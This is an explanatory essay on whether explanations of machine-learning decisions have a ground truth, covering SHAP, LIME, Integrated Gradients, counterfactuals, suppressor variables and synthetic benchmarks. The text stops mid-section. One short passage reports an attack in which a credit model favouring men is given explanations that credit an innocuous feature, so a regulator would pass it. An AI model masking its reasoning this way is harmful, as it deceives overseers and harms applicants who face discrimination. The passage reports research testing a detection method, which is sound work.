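# Whether explanations of machine-learning decisions can have a ground truth

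## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and what could make it true

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, which scans a radiologist looks at first and which patients a clinic calls in for tests. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the model gave a particular output in a particular case. Over the last decade, researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) have built dozens of methods for producing these explanations, but different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same case. This raises the question of whether one of them can be the true one, as one of two conflicting diagnoses can be.

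*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts diabetes from the Pima data, a collection of medical records of women of Pima heritage (the Pima are a Native American people in Arizona). The network classed one woman as diabetic. She was 37, with a glucose reading of 154 and a body mass index (BMI) of 31.3, according to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026). Four standard methods each explained this prediction differently. One, which uses gradients, put most of the weight on a score for diabetes in the family. The other three all gave glucose a large part in the result but disagreed about BMI. SHAP counted her BMI as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. A doctor with only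 the SHAP chart would conclude that the woman's weight had lowered her predicted risk, and a colleague with the Integrated Gradients chart would conclude the opposite.

### Models, features and black boxes

A model here is a function, learned from data, that turns inputs about a case into a prediction or decision. Each input is called a feature. The Pima data have eight features, including age, glucose, BMI and number of pregnancies. In a photograph, every pixel is a feature. To train a model, a computer goes through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit those outcomes well.

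Some models are simple enough to read. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how a higher BMI changes the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself. Neural networks have too many weights to understand this way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, count 941 weights in a small network that predicts law students' grades from three features, and the leading networks of that time already had more than ten million. People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it works, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps the details secret.

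The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Most post-hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the decision. The number's sign shows the direction in which the feature pushed the decision.

### How the main methods work

In what follows, f(x) is the model's output for a case x, and xᵢ is the value of feature i.

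Gradient explanations rest on a simple idea: change one feature very slightly, leave the rest alone, and see how fast the output moves. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, take these rates of change as the explanation:

eᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

A positive gradient means that a small increase in the feature would raise the predicted probability, and the gradient's size measures how strongly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients to make saliency maps, which highlight the areas of a photograph that count most towards the predicted class. However, the gradient can be zero even for a feature that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a model whose output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays constant. At x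 = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers a wider neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, have it create many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and run the model on every copy. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. LIME then fits a simple model g to the weighted results, choosing the g that minimises

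L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

πₓ is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g imitates f under that weighting, and Ω penalizes the complexity of g. In practice g is a linear model with a few terms, and its coefficients are the explanation. Somebody has to decide how far the neighbourhood reaches and what the altered copies look like. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

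Features that act jointly pose a further problem, because it is unclear how to divide the credit. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, illustrate it with an observer who will call a creature a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. Does the verdict depend wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or partly on each? For an answer Lundberg and Lee turned to game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction, the best guess about a patient of whom one knows nothing, and reveals her features one at a time. With each feature the expected prediction moves, and the feature gets credit for the move. Since the size of the move depends on what came before, SHAP averages over every possible order:

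φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ], summed over all n! orders

In this formula, n is the number of features, B is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(B) is the expected prediction for a person when only the features in B are known. Eight features can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so software usually estimates the average over all orders. The resulting values for the features add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

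Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs the blind spot of plain gradients. The user first picks a baseline, meaning the reference case or group with which to compare the case; for photographs Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image. The method then travels in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

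IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for x and x′, so a feature responsible for the whole difference can no longer receive an attribution of zero.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on a function simple enough to work through by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, a baseline where both are 0, and a case where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to this case, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley rule, on which SHAP is based, changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. The output rises only when the second input changes, because until then one input is still 0, so each input gets half the credit.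 Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the attribution methods into one notation, go further and hold that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct. Mathematicians can prove that only one method meets a given list of requirements, but this supports the method only as far as the requirements themselves are justified. Sometimes the proof also fails. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients and offer four replacements.

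Similar arithmetic suggests how the woman's BMI could get opposite signs. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the patient's value minus the average value. Suppose that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk and that 31.3 is slightly below the comparison group's average. SHAP then gives BMI a negative number, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives it a positive one, and each is correct for the comparison it makes. The actual network is not linear, however, and Rawal and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that LIME and SHAP often run the model on artificial patients unlike any in the data. The different comparisons could therefore explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

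Counterfactual explanations do without shares. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. In the example that Wachter and colleagues use, a bank turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. The statement is meant for the decision subject, the person about whom the model or the bank decides, and it requires no knowledge of the model's interior. To find one, a computer searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

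λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The computer raises λ step by step until the output comes close enough to y′.

On the Pima data, this search found, for example, that one woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. For another woman, it changed both glucose and insulin. The results depend heavily on how the distance d is measured. In the same paper, the search looked for the smallest change that would have given an average prediction to a law student with a grade average of 3.7 and an entrance-test score of 48. With plain squared distance, the nearest answer included a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. After Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature by its typical spread and switched to absolute differences, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the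 test score dropped to 32.4. They do not think the single closest counterfactual is always the most useful, and they recommend giving people several.

### Ground truth, and why explanations come without it

In ordinary machine learning, the ground truth is a label in the data, an independently known correct answer against which one can score a model's output. Each Pima record, for example, has a label for whether the woman showed signs of diabetes by World Health Organization criteria, such as a glucose level of at least 200 mg/dl two hours after a test dose. To test a model, researchers hold back some labelled cases during training, have the model predict their labels, and count the errors. Baehrens and colleagues did this with a classifier for iris flowers, which got 4 of 50 unseen flowers wrong.

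They then explained the same 50 classifications, but they could not count how many explanations were correct. A botanist can identify a flower's species, whereas determining how much petal width contributed to a classifier's decision requires first choosing a rule for dividing credit, and the methods disagree about which rule to use. Christoph Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that only simulated data can provide something like it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compare the situation to clustering, where a program sorts data into groups that nobody has defined beforehand. A researcher can check whether the groups are compact or stable, but has no correct grouping to compare them with.

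Without a ground truth to check against, it is also hard to tell whether a strange explanation comes from a fault in the model or in the explanation method. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf as well as the insect. The method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network recognises this butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on. They found no empirical test that could distinguish the two kinds of fault, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead.

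### Three things an explanation can be true of

Much of the confusion comes from not specifying what an explanation is about. It can be about the world that produced the data, such as what makes people diabetic. It can be about the model, such as which features affect its output. Or it can be about the reasons the institution using the model had for treating someone as it did.

Early work on gradients already distinguished the world from the model. Baehrens and colleagues define their explanation twice with nearly the same formula, once for the real probabilities in the population, which nobody has access to, and once for the probabilities a model has learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise separate ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour. They use the latter, so a good explanation reports what the model relies on, even if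 that is a spurious correlation. The two ground truths can differ because data rarely determine a single model. Different models that predict about equally well on the same data are called a Rashomon set. Two models in such a set may rely on different features, so that an explanation true of one is false of the other, while the facts about diabetes are the same for both.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which patients' identification numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data can score well by relying on the number. An explanation that ranks "patient ID" first is then correct about the model, though absurd as an account of the disease. An explanation that listed the patient's symptoms would make medical sense but would describe the model falsely.

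Suppose a hospital uses this model and calls a patient in for tests. If she asks why, the hospital can truthfully answer that it invites everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a certain threshold, because it would rather test too many people than miss a sick one. That is the hospital's reason, and it includes neither her ID number nor her symptoms. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for this when they write that an explanation may concern the functionality of a model or the rationale and criteria for a decision. People chose the threshold and decided whether a doctor may overrule the model, and no gradient of f contains those choices. Scholars who want to study these choices too call the whole arrangement sociotechnical, meaning that one should study the technical system together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

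Counterfactual explanations are easy to misread. The statement about insulin tells a woman what would have changed her score. The method doesn't address whether changing her insulin would protect her from diabetes, because it treats the features as independent of one another. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the model to a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, whether or not astrology is true. They add that counterfactuals drawn from an accurate causal model may eventually help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of danger.

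Whether an explanation is true of the world can also depend on which population it is applied to. It might be true of the women in the Pima records and misleading about patients elsewhere. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* (2025) criticises the many studies that trained algorithms on Pima data and overlooked how much the prevalence of diabetes differs between populations.

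### Faithfulness and plausibility

When an explanation is meant to describe the model, its faithfulness and its plausibility are separate qualities, and it can have one without the other. Faithfulness, which some authors call "fidelity", is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look odd, because it describes what the model actually does.

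Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to sort messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of messages outside its training set. LIME then traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it was implausible, which exposed a classifier that would have failed on messages from anywhere else.

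Researchers have often rewarded plausible explanations by accident. Rawal and colleagues complain that evaluators tend to rate an explanation of an image model's decision as good if it marks the "correct" region, such as the butterfly, without checking whether the model used that region. People can also exploit this mistake deliberately. Rawal and colleagues reproduced one such attack and tested their own scoring method, AXE, on it. In the attack, a credit model favours men, but LIME or SHAP attributes its decisions to an innocuous feature, so a regulator who went by plausibility would pass the model.

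An honest explanation may still be faithful to the model only within limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare LIME and similar methods to Newtonian physics, an approximation that serves engineers well because they know where it fails. A loan applicant who receives a local approximation usually doesn't know where it fails, and may mistake it for a description of how the whole model works. The applicant may then challenge the wrong thing, which would weaken contestability, the practical ability of a person subject to a decision to challenge it and have it reviewed.

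### Four positions

There are four main positions on whether one of several conflicting explanations can be the true one. The first is that the model is a fixed function, and an explanation either describes that function's behavior correctly or doesn't. The second is that there is no unique true explanation, because incompatible explanations can each follow from reasonable requirements, and nothing in the model determines which requirements are right. The third is that truth depends on the question asked, so the statement about the woman's BMI becomes true or false only once someone has specified whom she is being compared with and what the answer is for. The fourth is that institutions and communities settle what counts as a good explanation, through the standards that courts, professions and the people affected apply to the reasons they are given.

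## The case that explanations answer to facts about the model

Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, so the model is a fully specified function. Anyone with access to it can change an input and see how the output changes. For example, it is either true or false that an applicant's risk score would fall if her income were £1,000 higher and nothing else in her record changed. Claims about what a circuit inside the network computes are also either true or false. People who believe explanations can be objectively correct reason from this that if an explanation is a claim about the function, then the function determines whether it is true, and two explanations that really contradict each other cannot both be right.

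Some explanations are plainly wrong about what the model computes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts who will die within five years. The model's inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. One version of SHAP still gave BMI a share of the credit for the model's predictions, because BMI correlates with features the model does use.

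### Randomisation checks

Adebayo and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so a map of what the network relies on should change when the weights do. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, sometimes in every layer and sometimes one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test they used networks trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two ways of making saliency maps, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map can't explain what a particular network learned about birds, though it may trace a bird's outline well.

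*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies the earlier verdict on guided backpropagation, reporting that the test's outcome depends on the images. When each picture contained several objects and different networks learned to name different ones, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. The principle behind the test still holds, but a failure on one set of images does not show that a method always ignores the model.

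In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) varied what networks learned by training them on different versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, which helped the networks tell the animals apart. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it was uninformative. A third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. They ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time once the watermark stopped being informative.

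Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, barely reflected the difference. They gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average pixel, regardless of which data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, compared with 2% or 3% for whether the watermark had been a clue in training.

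This is strong evidence against treating such maps as a record of what a network learned, but weaker evidence that the maps are false of the network, because a network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one. Networks trained without watermarks did do worse on pictures where mostly dogs had them. When Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark instead of light, the networks were about as accurate as before, but some methods now gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. This is harder to excuse, although for methods with a baseline of zero, the switch turns the reference image from black to white, which may account for part of it.

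### Methods that define their own success

A sorting program is correct if it puts a list in order, regardless of how it works. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that explanation methods have no such independent standard of correctness. Researchers typically design an algorithm and then demonstrate it on a few datasets. The paper that introduced LIME, for instance, never defines which features LIME should highlight. The algorithm itself defines importance, so LIME cannot be wrong. Haufe and colleagues consider the mathematical requirements behind Integrated Gradients meaningful checks, but think they still do not define a correct explanation.

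In *Position* (July 2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined any goal for explanations. These figures are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53% had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Of those surveyed, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

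Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify what an explanation is about and whom it is for. The definition need not be purely mathematical, but some experiment should be able to refute the claims that follow from it. One objection is that deep learning was also very successful despite having little theory to explain it. They answer that deep learning's predictions kept getting more accurate, which was a clear sign of progress, and that explainability has no comparable sign. About three quarters of the people they surveyed found the methods at least moderately helpful, but people can be enthusiastic about an explanation they have misread.

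### Suppressor variables

Haufe and colleagues use a small example to show how misreadings arise. Suppose a model must predict Y, which is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, from two measurements. X₂ is a disturbance that is independent of Y, so knowing it does not help anyone guess who is sick. X₁ contains the signal, but the disturbance contaminates it:

X₁ = Y − X₂

If X₁ is −3, the patient may be healthy with a disturbance of 3 or sick with a disturbance of 4. Adding X₂ to X₁ settles which, because the sum is Y. The best linear model therefore gives each feature a weight of 1 and is always right. Someone who reads the weights would conclude that X₂ is as good a sign of illness as X₁, although sick and healthy patients have the same range of values for X₂.

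Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model needs the patient's sex to interpret the marker, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

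A suppressor can also get a misleading sign. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a glucose test, against instructions. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes. Leaving the noise aside, a reading of 129 fits a healthy patient with C = 110 and a diabetic one with C = 10. For a given reading, then, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and Shapley values count carbohydrates as evidence against it. That is sound reasoning about the reading, but nobody should infer that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

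### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that rules out credit for suppressors. A method has the statistical association property if it treats a feature as important only when the feature is statistically associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y

where eⱼ is the number that the method gives to feature j. The arrow runs one way only. A method may overlook an associated feature, but it may not credit an unrelated one. They argue that people assume this property whenever they use attributions to find faults in a model, discover new causes of a disease or choose what to change in the world.

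Most methods lack it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a noisier version of the example, with two correlated features, only one of them informative. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network layer by layer, all gave the suppressor a non-zero number. The nearest counterfactual always involved changing the suppressor. Partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output for each value of a feature, also varied with it. Considering only the top-ranked features does not help, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

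Permutation importance and pixel flipping also fail, which affects how researchers test explanations. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy drops, and pixel flipping does much the same by deleting features. Researchers often use such deletions to judge whether another method is faithful. In the suppressor example, deleting X₂ leaves the model with the contaminated X₁, and its predictions get worse. A method that assigns importance to X₂ therefore passes the test, because the test has the same flaw.

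A few methods assign the suppressor zero importance. The simplest, Pattern, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the first example, the output equals Y and X₂ is unrelated to Y, so their covariance is zero. The others are FIRM and M-plots, which measure how the expected output varies with a feature in the actual data, and a variant of the Shapley value that divides the explained variance among the features. All of these methods use the correlations in the data as well as the model's function.

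The property is only a minimum. It determines which features must get zero but not how much the others should get, so many conflicting attributions can satisfy it. It also fails when features matter only in combination. If Y is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 when they match, the tosses together determine Y. But neither toss alone helps predict it, so the property would require giving both zero. Martin and Haufe accept that the association of single features is not enough when features interact. Their method computes Shapley values as if the other features had been set by intervention instead of observed. In the breakfast case, this gives carbohydrates no importance. But the method requires knowing what causes what in the data, which observation alone generally cannot establish.

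### What it means for a model to use a feature

The claim that the model X₁ + X₂ uses X₂ is true or false depending on which of the following facts the speaker means. If someone edits a patient's record to raise X₂ by 1 and leaves X₁ alone, the output rises by 1. If the disturbance that X₂ measures increases by 1, X₁ falls by 1 and the output does not change. Across real patients, the output is unrelated to X₂, but without X₂ the model would make mistakes.

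Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex. The model may be using a link between sex and job performance in its data, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score. An auditor who sees only the weight cannot tell which.

Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity inside SHAP. The method needs the expected prediction when only some features are known, and there are two ways to compute it:

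v(S) = E[f(x) | S]  or  v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)]

The first version uses the known features S to make better guesses about the unknown ones, as one might guess a person's weight from their height. It gave credit to BMI in the mortality model. The second version sets the known features directly and breaks their link to the others, so a feature the model does not use gets no credit.

Chen and colleagues tried both versions on two tasks. In a model of loan defaults, they set the features with the highest attributions to their average values, one after another. The applicants' predicted risk fell far more when they used the second version, because it picked out features that the model uses. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and tested which version was better at finding those 40. The first version did better, because it spread credit over correlated genes, including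 relevant ones that the model did not use. They conclude that the second version is true to the model and the first is true to the data.

Haufe and colleagues are among the strongest advocates of objective correctness, but they judge an explanation against the data the model learned from as well as the model itself, and for some purposes against the causes behind the data. If the features were independent of each other, the same weights of 1 and 1 would mean something different, because each feature would contribute its own evidence about Y. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions show causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

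### Benchmarks with planted answers

When real data do not show which features matter, researchers can generate synthetic data for which they choose those features in advance. They then train a model on the data and score explanations of its decisions against the chosen features. Unlike regions that doctors mark by hand on a scan, this standard does not depend on anyone's judgement about individual cases.

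*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) used image-classification tasks in which the correct explanation was known to be the pixels that made up T-shaped and L-shaped figures. Each task had 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the easiest task, either the T appeared in one corner or the L appeared in another, and the network had to identify which was present. In a harder one, the figures could be anywhere and rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. In a third, both figures appeared, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether they matched. The backgrounds were pure noise, photographs, or smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated and background pixels can act as suppressors.

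Researchers tested 16 explanation methods on three types of model, with each type averaging above 85% accuracy. No method was best in every test, and smoothed backgrounds made most explanations worse. On the task with moving figures and smoothed backgrounds, an edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the model, beat nearly every method. Different types of model could be similarly accurate but have explanations of very different quality.

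Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took their ground truth from the model's behaviour. They turned pictures of computer-generated birds, made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails, into black silhouettes and trained a network to recognise 47 species. To measure how much the wings mattered for a given bird, they removed them and recorded how far the network's output changed. For a second dataset, they converted each outline into a time series by measuring the distance from the bird's centre to successive points on its edge. The third was a table with three features, where the ground truth was the change in output after lowering one feature by a hundredth of its range. The table below gives the average overlap between explanation and ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match.

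| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

Most scores are poor, and the one excellent score, for gradients on the table data, is less impressive than it looks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the right answer for that data as almost exactly what a gradient measures, which is how the output responds to a tiny change in one feature. If they had set each feature to zero instead, methods that use a baseline of zero would probably have done better. The results also depend on the choice of score. On the silhouettes, LIME was far ahead under a different measure at 0.93, while plain gradients scored 0.50, no better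 than chance.

Planted answers therefore depend on a prior definition of importance, and the two benchmarks use different definitions. In the model X₁ + X₂, lowering either feature by one step would change the output equally, so an explanation that gave X₂ no importance would be penalized under the procedure of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whereas the statistical association property would count any importance given to X₂ as an error.

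An answer planted in the data can also differ from what the model learned. A network might recognise the T by one corner alone, and an explanation that marked just that corner would be right about the network. Clark, Wilming and Haufe acknowledge this and include a score that penalises only credit given to pixels outside the figures. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) used planted words, only some of which predicted the label. The models were more than 97% accurate, but their attention weights, which show how strongly a network weighs each word, sometimes favoured similar words that predicted nothing.

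Results may not carry over to real models either, and they often don't carry over even between artificial tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task in XAI-TRIS but generalised poorly to most of the others. Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks can validate a method only in part, since no artificial dataset covers everything that happens in practice. Benchmarks are more useful for refuting claims. A single clean counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute the claim that a method always finds the features related to the target.

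### A criterion for each use

Haufe and colleagues are not much troubled by the objection that every benchmark presupposes some notion of importance, because they do not think one notion should serve every purpose. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which unused inputs could be removed. No single explanation meets all three needs. They propose finding out what each group needs to know, turning that into a formal problem, and only then designing a method and testing it against the problem. Whether an explanation is correct would then depend on the question being asked, but it would be an objective matter once that question was fixed.

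Counterfactual explanations show how an explanation could be judged against facts about the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite them as a rare case of a well-specified goal, finding the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Haufe and colleagues list them among the methods that attribute importance to suppressors. Both assessments can be right. It can be true that a different value of X₂ would have changed the model's decision, but that gives no reason to think that changing X₂ would make a patient healthier.

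A precisely stated problem may still be unsolvable in practice. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommending the best real-world action to someone a model has turned down generally requires complete knowledge of the causes involved, which people rarely have. They also concede that no formal test can show whether a formal criterion captures what the people concerned wanted to know, and they recommend seeking agreement on that question among experts from different disciplines and professions.

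## The case that no unique true explanation exists

Haufe and colleagues hold that an explanation can be objectively correct once somebody has specified what it should show. By contrast, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model has no "true reason" for a decision, so a person who asks why a bank refused her a loan can only get one of many answers that fit the data and the model equally well. They are mainly concerned with disputes between opposed parties, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

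### From one decision to many explanations

The argument begins with the limited information available to an explanation method. For a loan applicant, the method has only her recorded features, the model's outputs and sometimes the training data. From these it can calculate how far she is from the boundary between approval and refusal, how steeply the score changes near her, or which change would take her across the boundary. It cannot identify causes that nobody recorded. Bordt and colleagues imagine a disease caused by smoking and a model trained on age and blood pressure, but not on smoking habits. An explanation might then point to age, but none could mention smoking.

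Someone who only wants to know what the model does can accept these points, so Bordt and colleagues add that even among the model's own features, there is no mathematically unique way to determine how much each one contributed. In the spider example, the function determines the verdict but not how much of it is due to the legs and how much to the wings.

Each attribution method has to add a rule of its own. LIME adds a neighbourhood and SHAP adds a comparison group. Other methods retrain the model without a feature, or measure how far a feature would have to move to reverse the decision. All of these are reasonable to measure, but they give different results. Bordt and colleagues showed this with a model that uses 12 features from US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and does so correctly for 87% of unseen people. They explained the model's prediction for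 one person with four methods: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a method based on counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave the person's age a large share, while the counterfactual method gave the largest share to capital gains. They anticipate the objection that these methods measure different aspects of the model, and reply that this is their point.

One decision can also have many counterfactual explanations. On the German Credit data, which describe borrowers by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. All of them are true, but a letter to the applicant has room for only a few, and nothing in the model determines which ones to include.

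The data do not determine the model either, as Rashomon sets show. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a patient's diabetes would get worse over a year. The two models were about equally accurate, at 71% and 74%, and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Yet even when both predicted the same thing for a patient, SHAP could explain the two predictions quite differently. For a typical borrower in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

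These comparisons between models are weaker evidence than the comparisons between methods. A bank uses one model, and an explanation of its decision isn't false just because it would be false of another model. But the comparisons do show that the data alone don't determine the explanation, since a bank that picks one of two equally accurate models also picks, perhaps without noticing, the reasons its customers will get.

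Like Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Bordt and colleagues compare explanations to clusterings, but they draw a stronger conclusion. They accept that sanity checks can exclude methods that ignore the model. For the remaining methods, they think asking which of two explanations is more correct makes no more sense than asking which of two clusterings is.

### One applicant and two comparison groups

A baseline can flip the sign of an attribution, as the case of the woman's BMI suggested. It can also change which feature comes out as the main reason, even when the model is simple enough to fit on one line. Suppose a lender uses the formula

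score = 3 × income + 2 × years in current job

with income in units of £10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 31. An applicant earns £40,000 and has been in her job for two years. She scores 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16, and the lender refuses her. Was the main reason her income or her short time in the job? The table shows how many points each feature cost her compared with two different groups.

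| Comparison group | Average income, average years | Average score | Shortfall from income | Shortfall from years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5, 6 | 27 | 3 × (5 − 4) = 3 | 2 × (6 − 2) = 8 |
| Applicants who just passed | 8, 4 | 32 | 3 × (8 − 4) = 12 | 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 |

The main reason is her short time in the job when she is compared with all applicants, but her income when she is compared with those who just passed. Both explanations are exact, and the features don't interact. In each row, the two shortfalls add up to the gap between her score and the group's average, 11 points in the first row and 16 in the second. These shortfalls are also her SHAP values for each group, with the sign reversed.

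Both comparisons are realistic. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that official commentary on US credit rules suggests both. Bordt and colleagues constructed a similar case with two population groups. When they compared a member of one group with everybody instead of with her own group, almost all of the SHAP attribution moved from one feature to the other.

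Sometimes the purpose of an explanation suggests a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, propose that a refused applicant may be best served by a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then receive no attribution, so the explanation covers only what she can change. However, Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that sometimes there is no compelling reason to prefer one baseline to another.

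### Two reasons, each sufficient

Another lender refuses a loan if the applicant's income is low or her debt is high. One applicant has both problems, and we compare her with an applicant who has a good income and little debt. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

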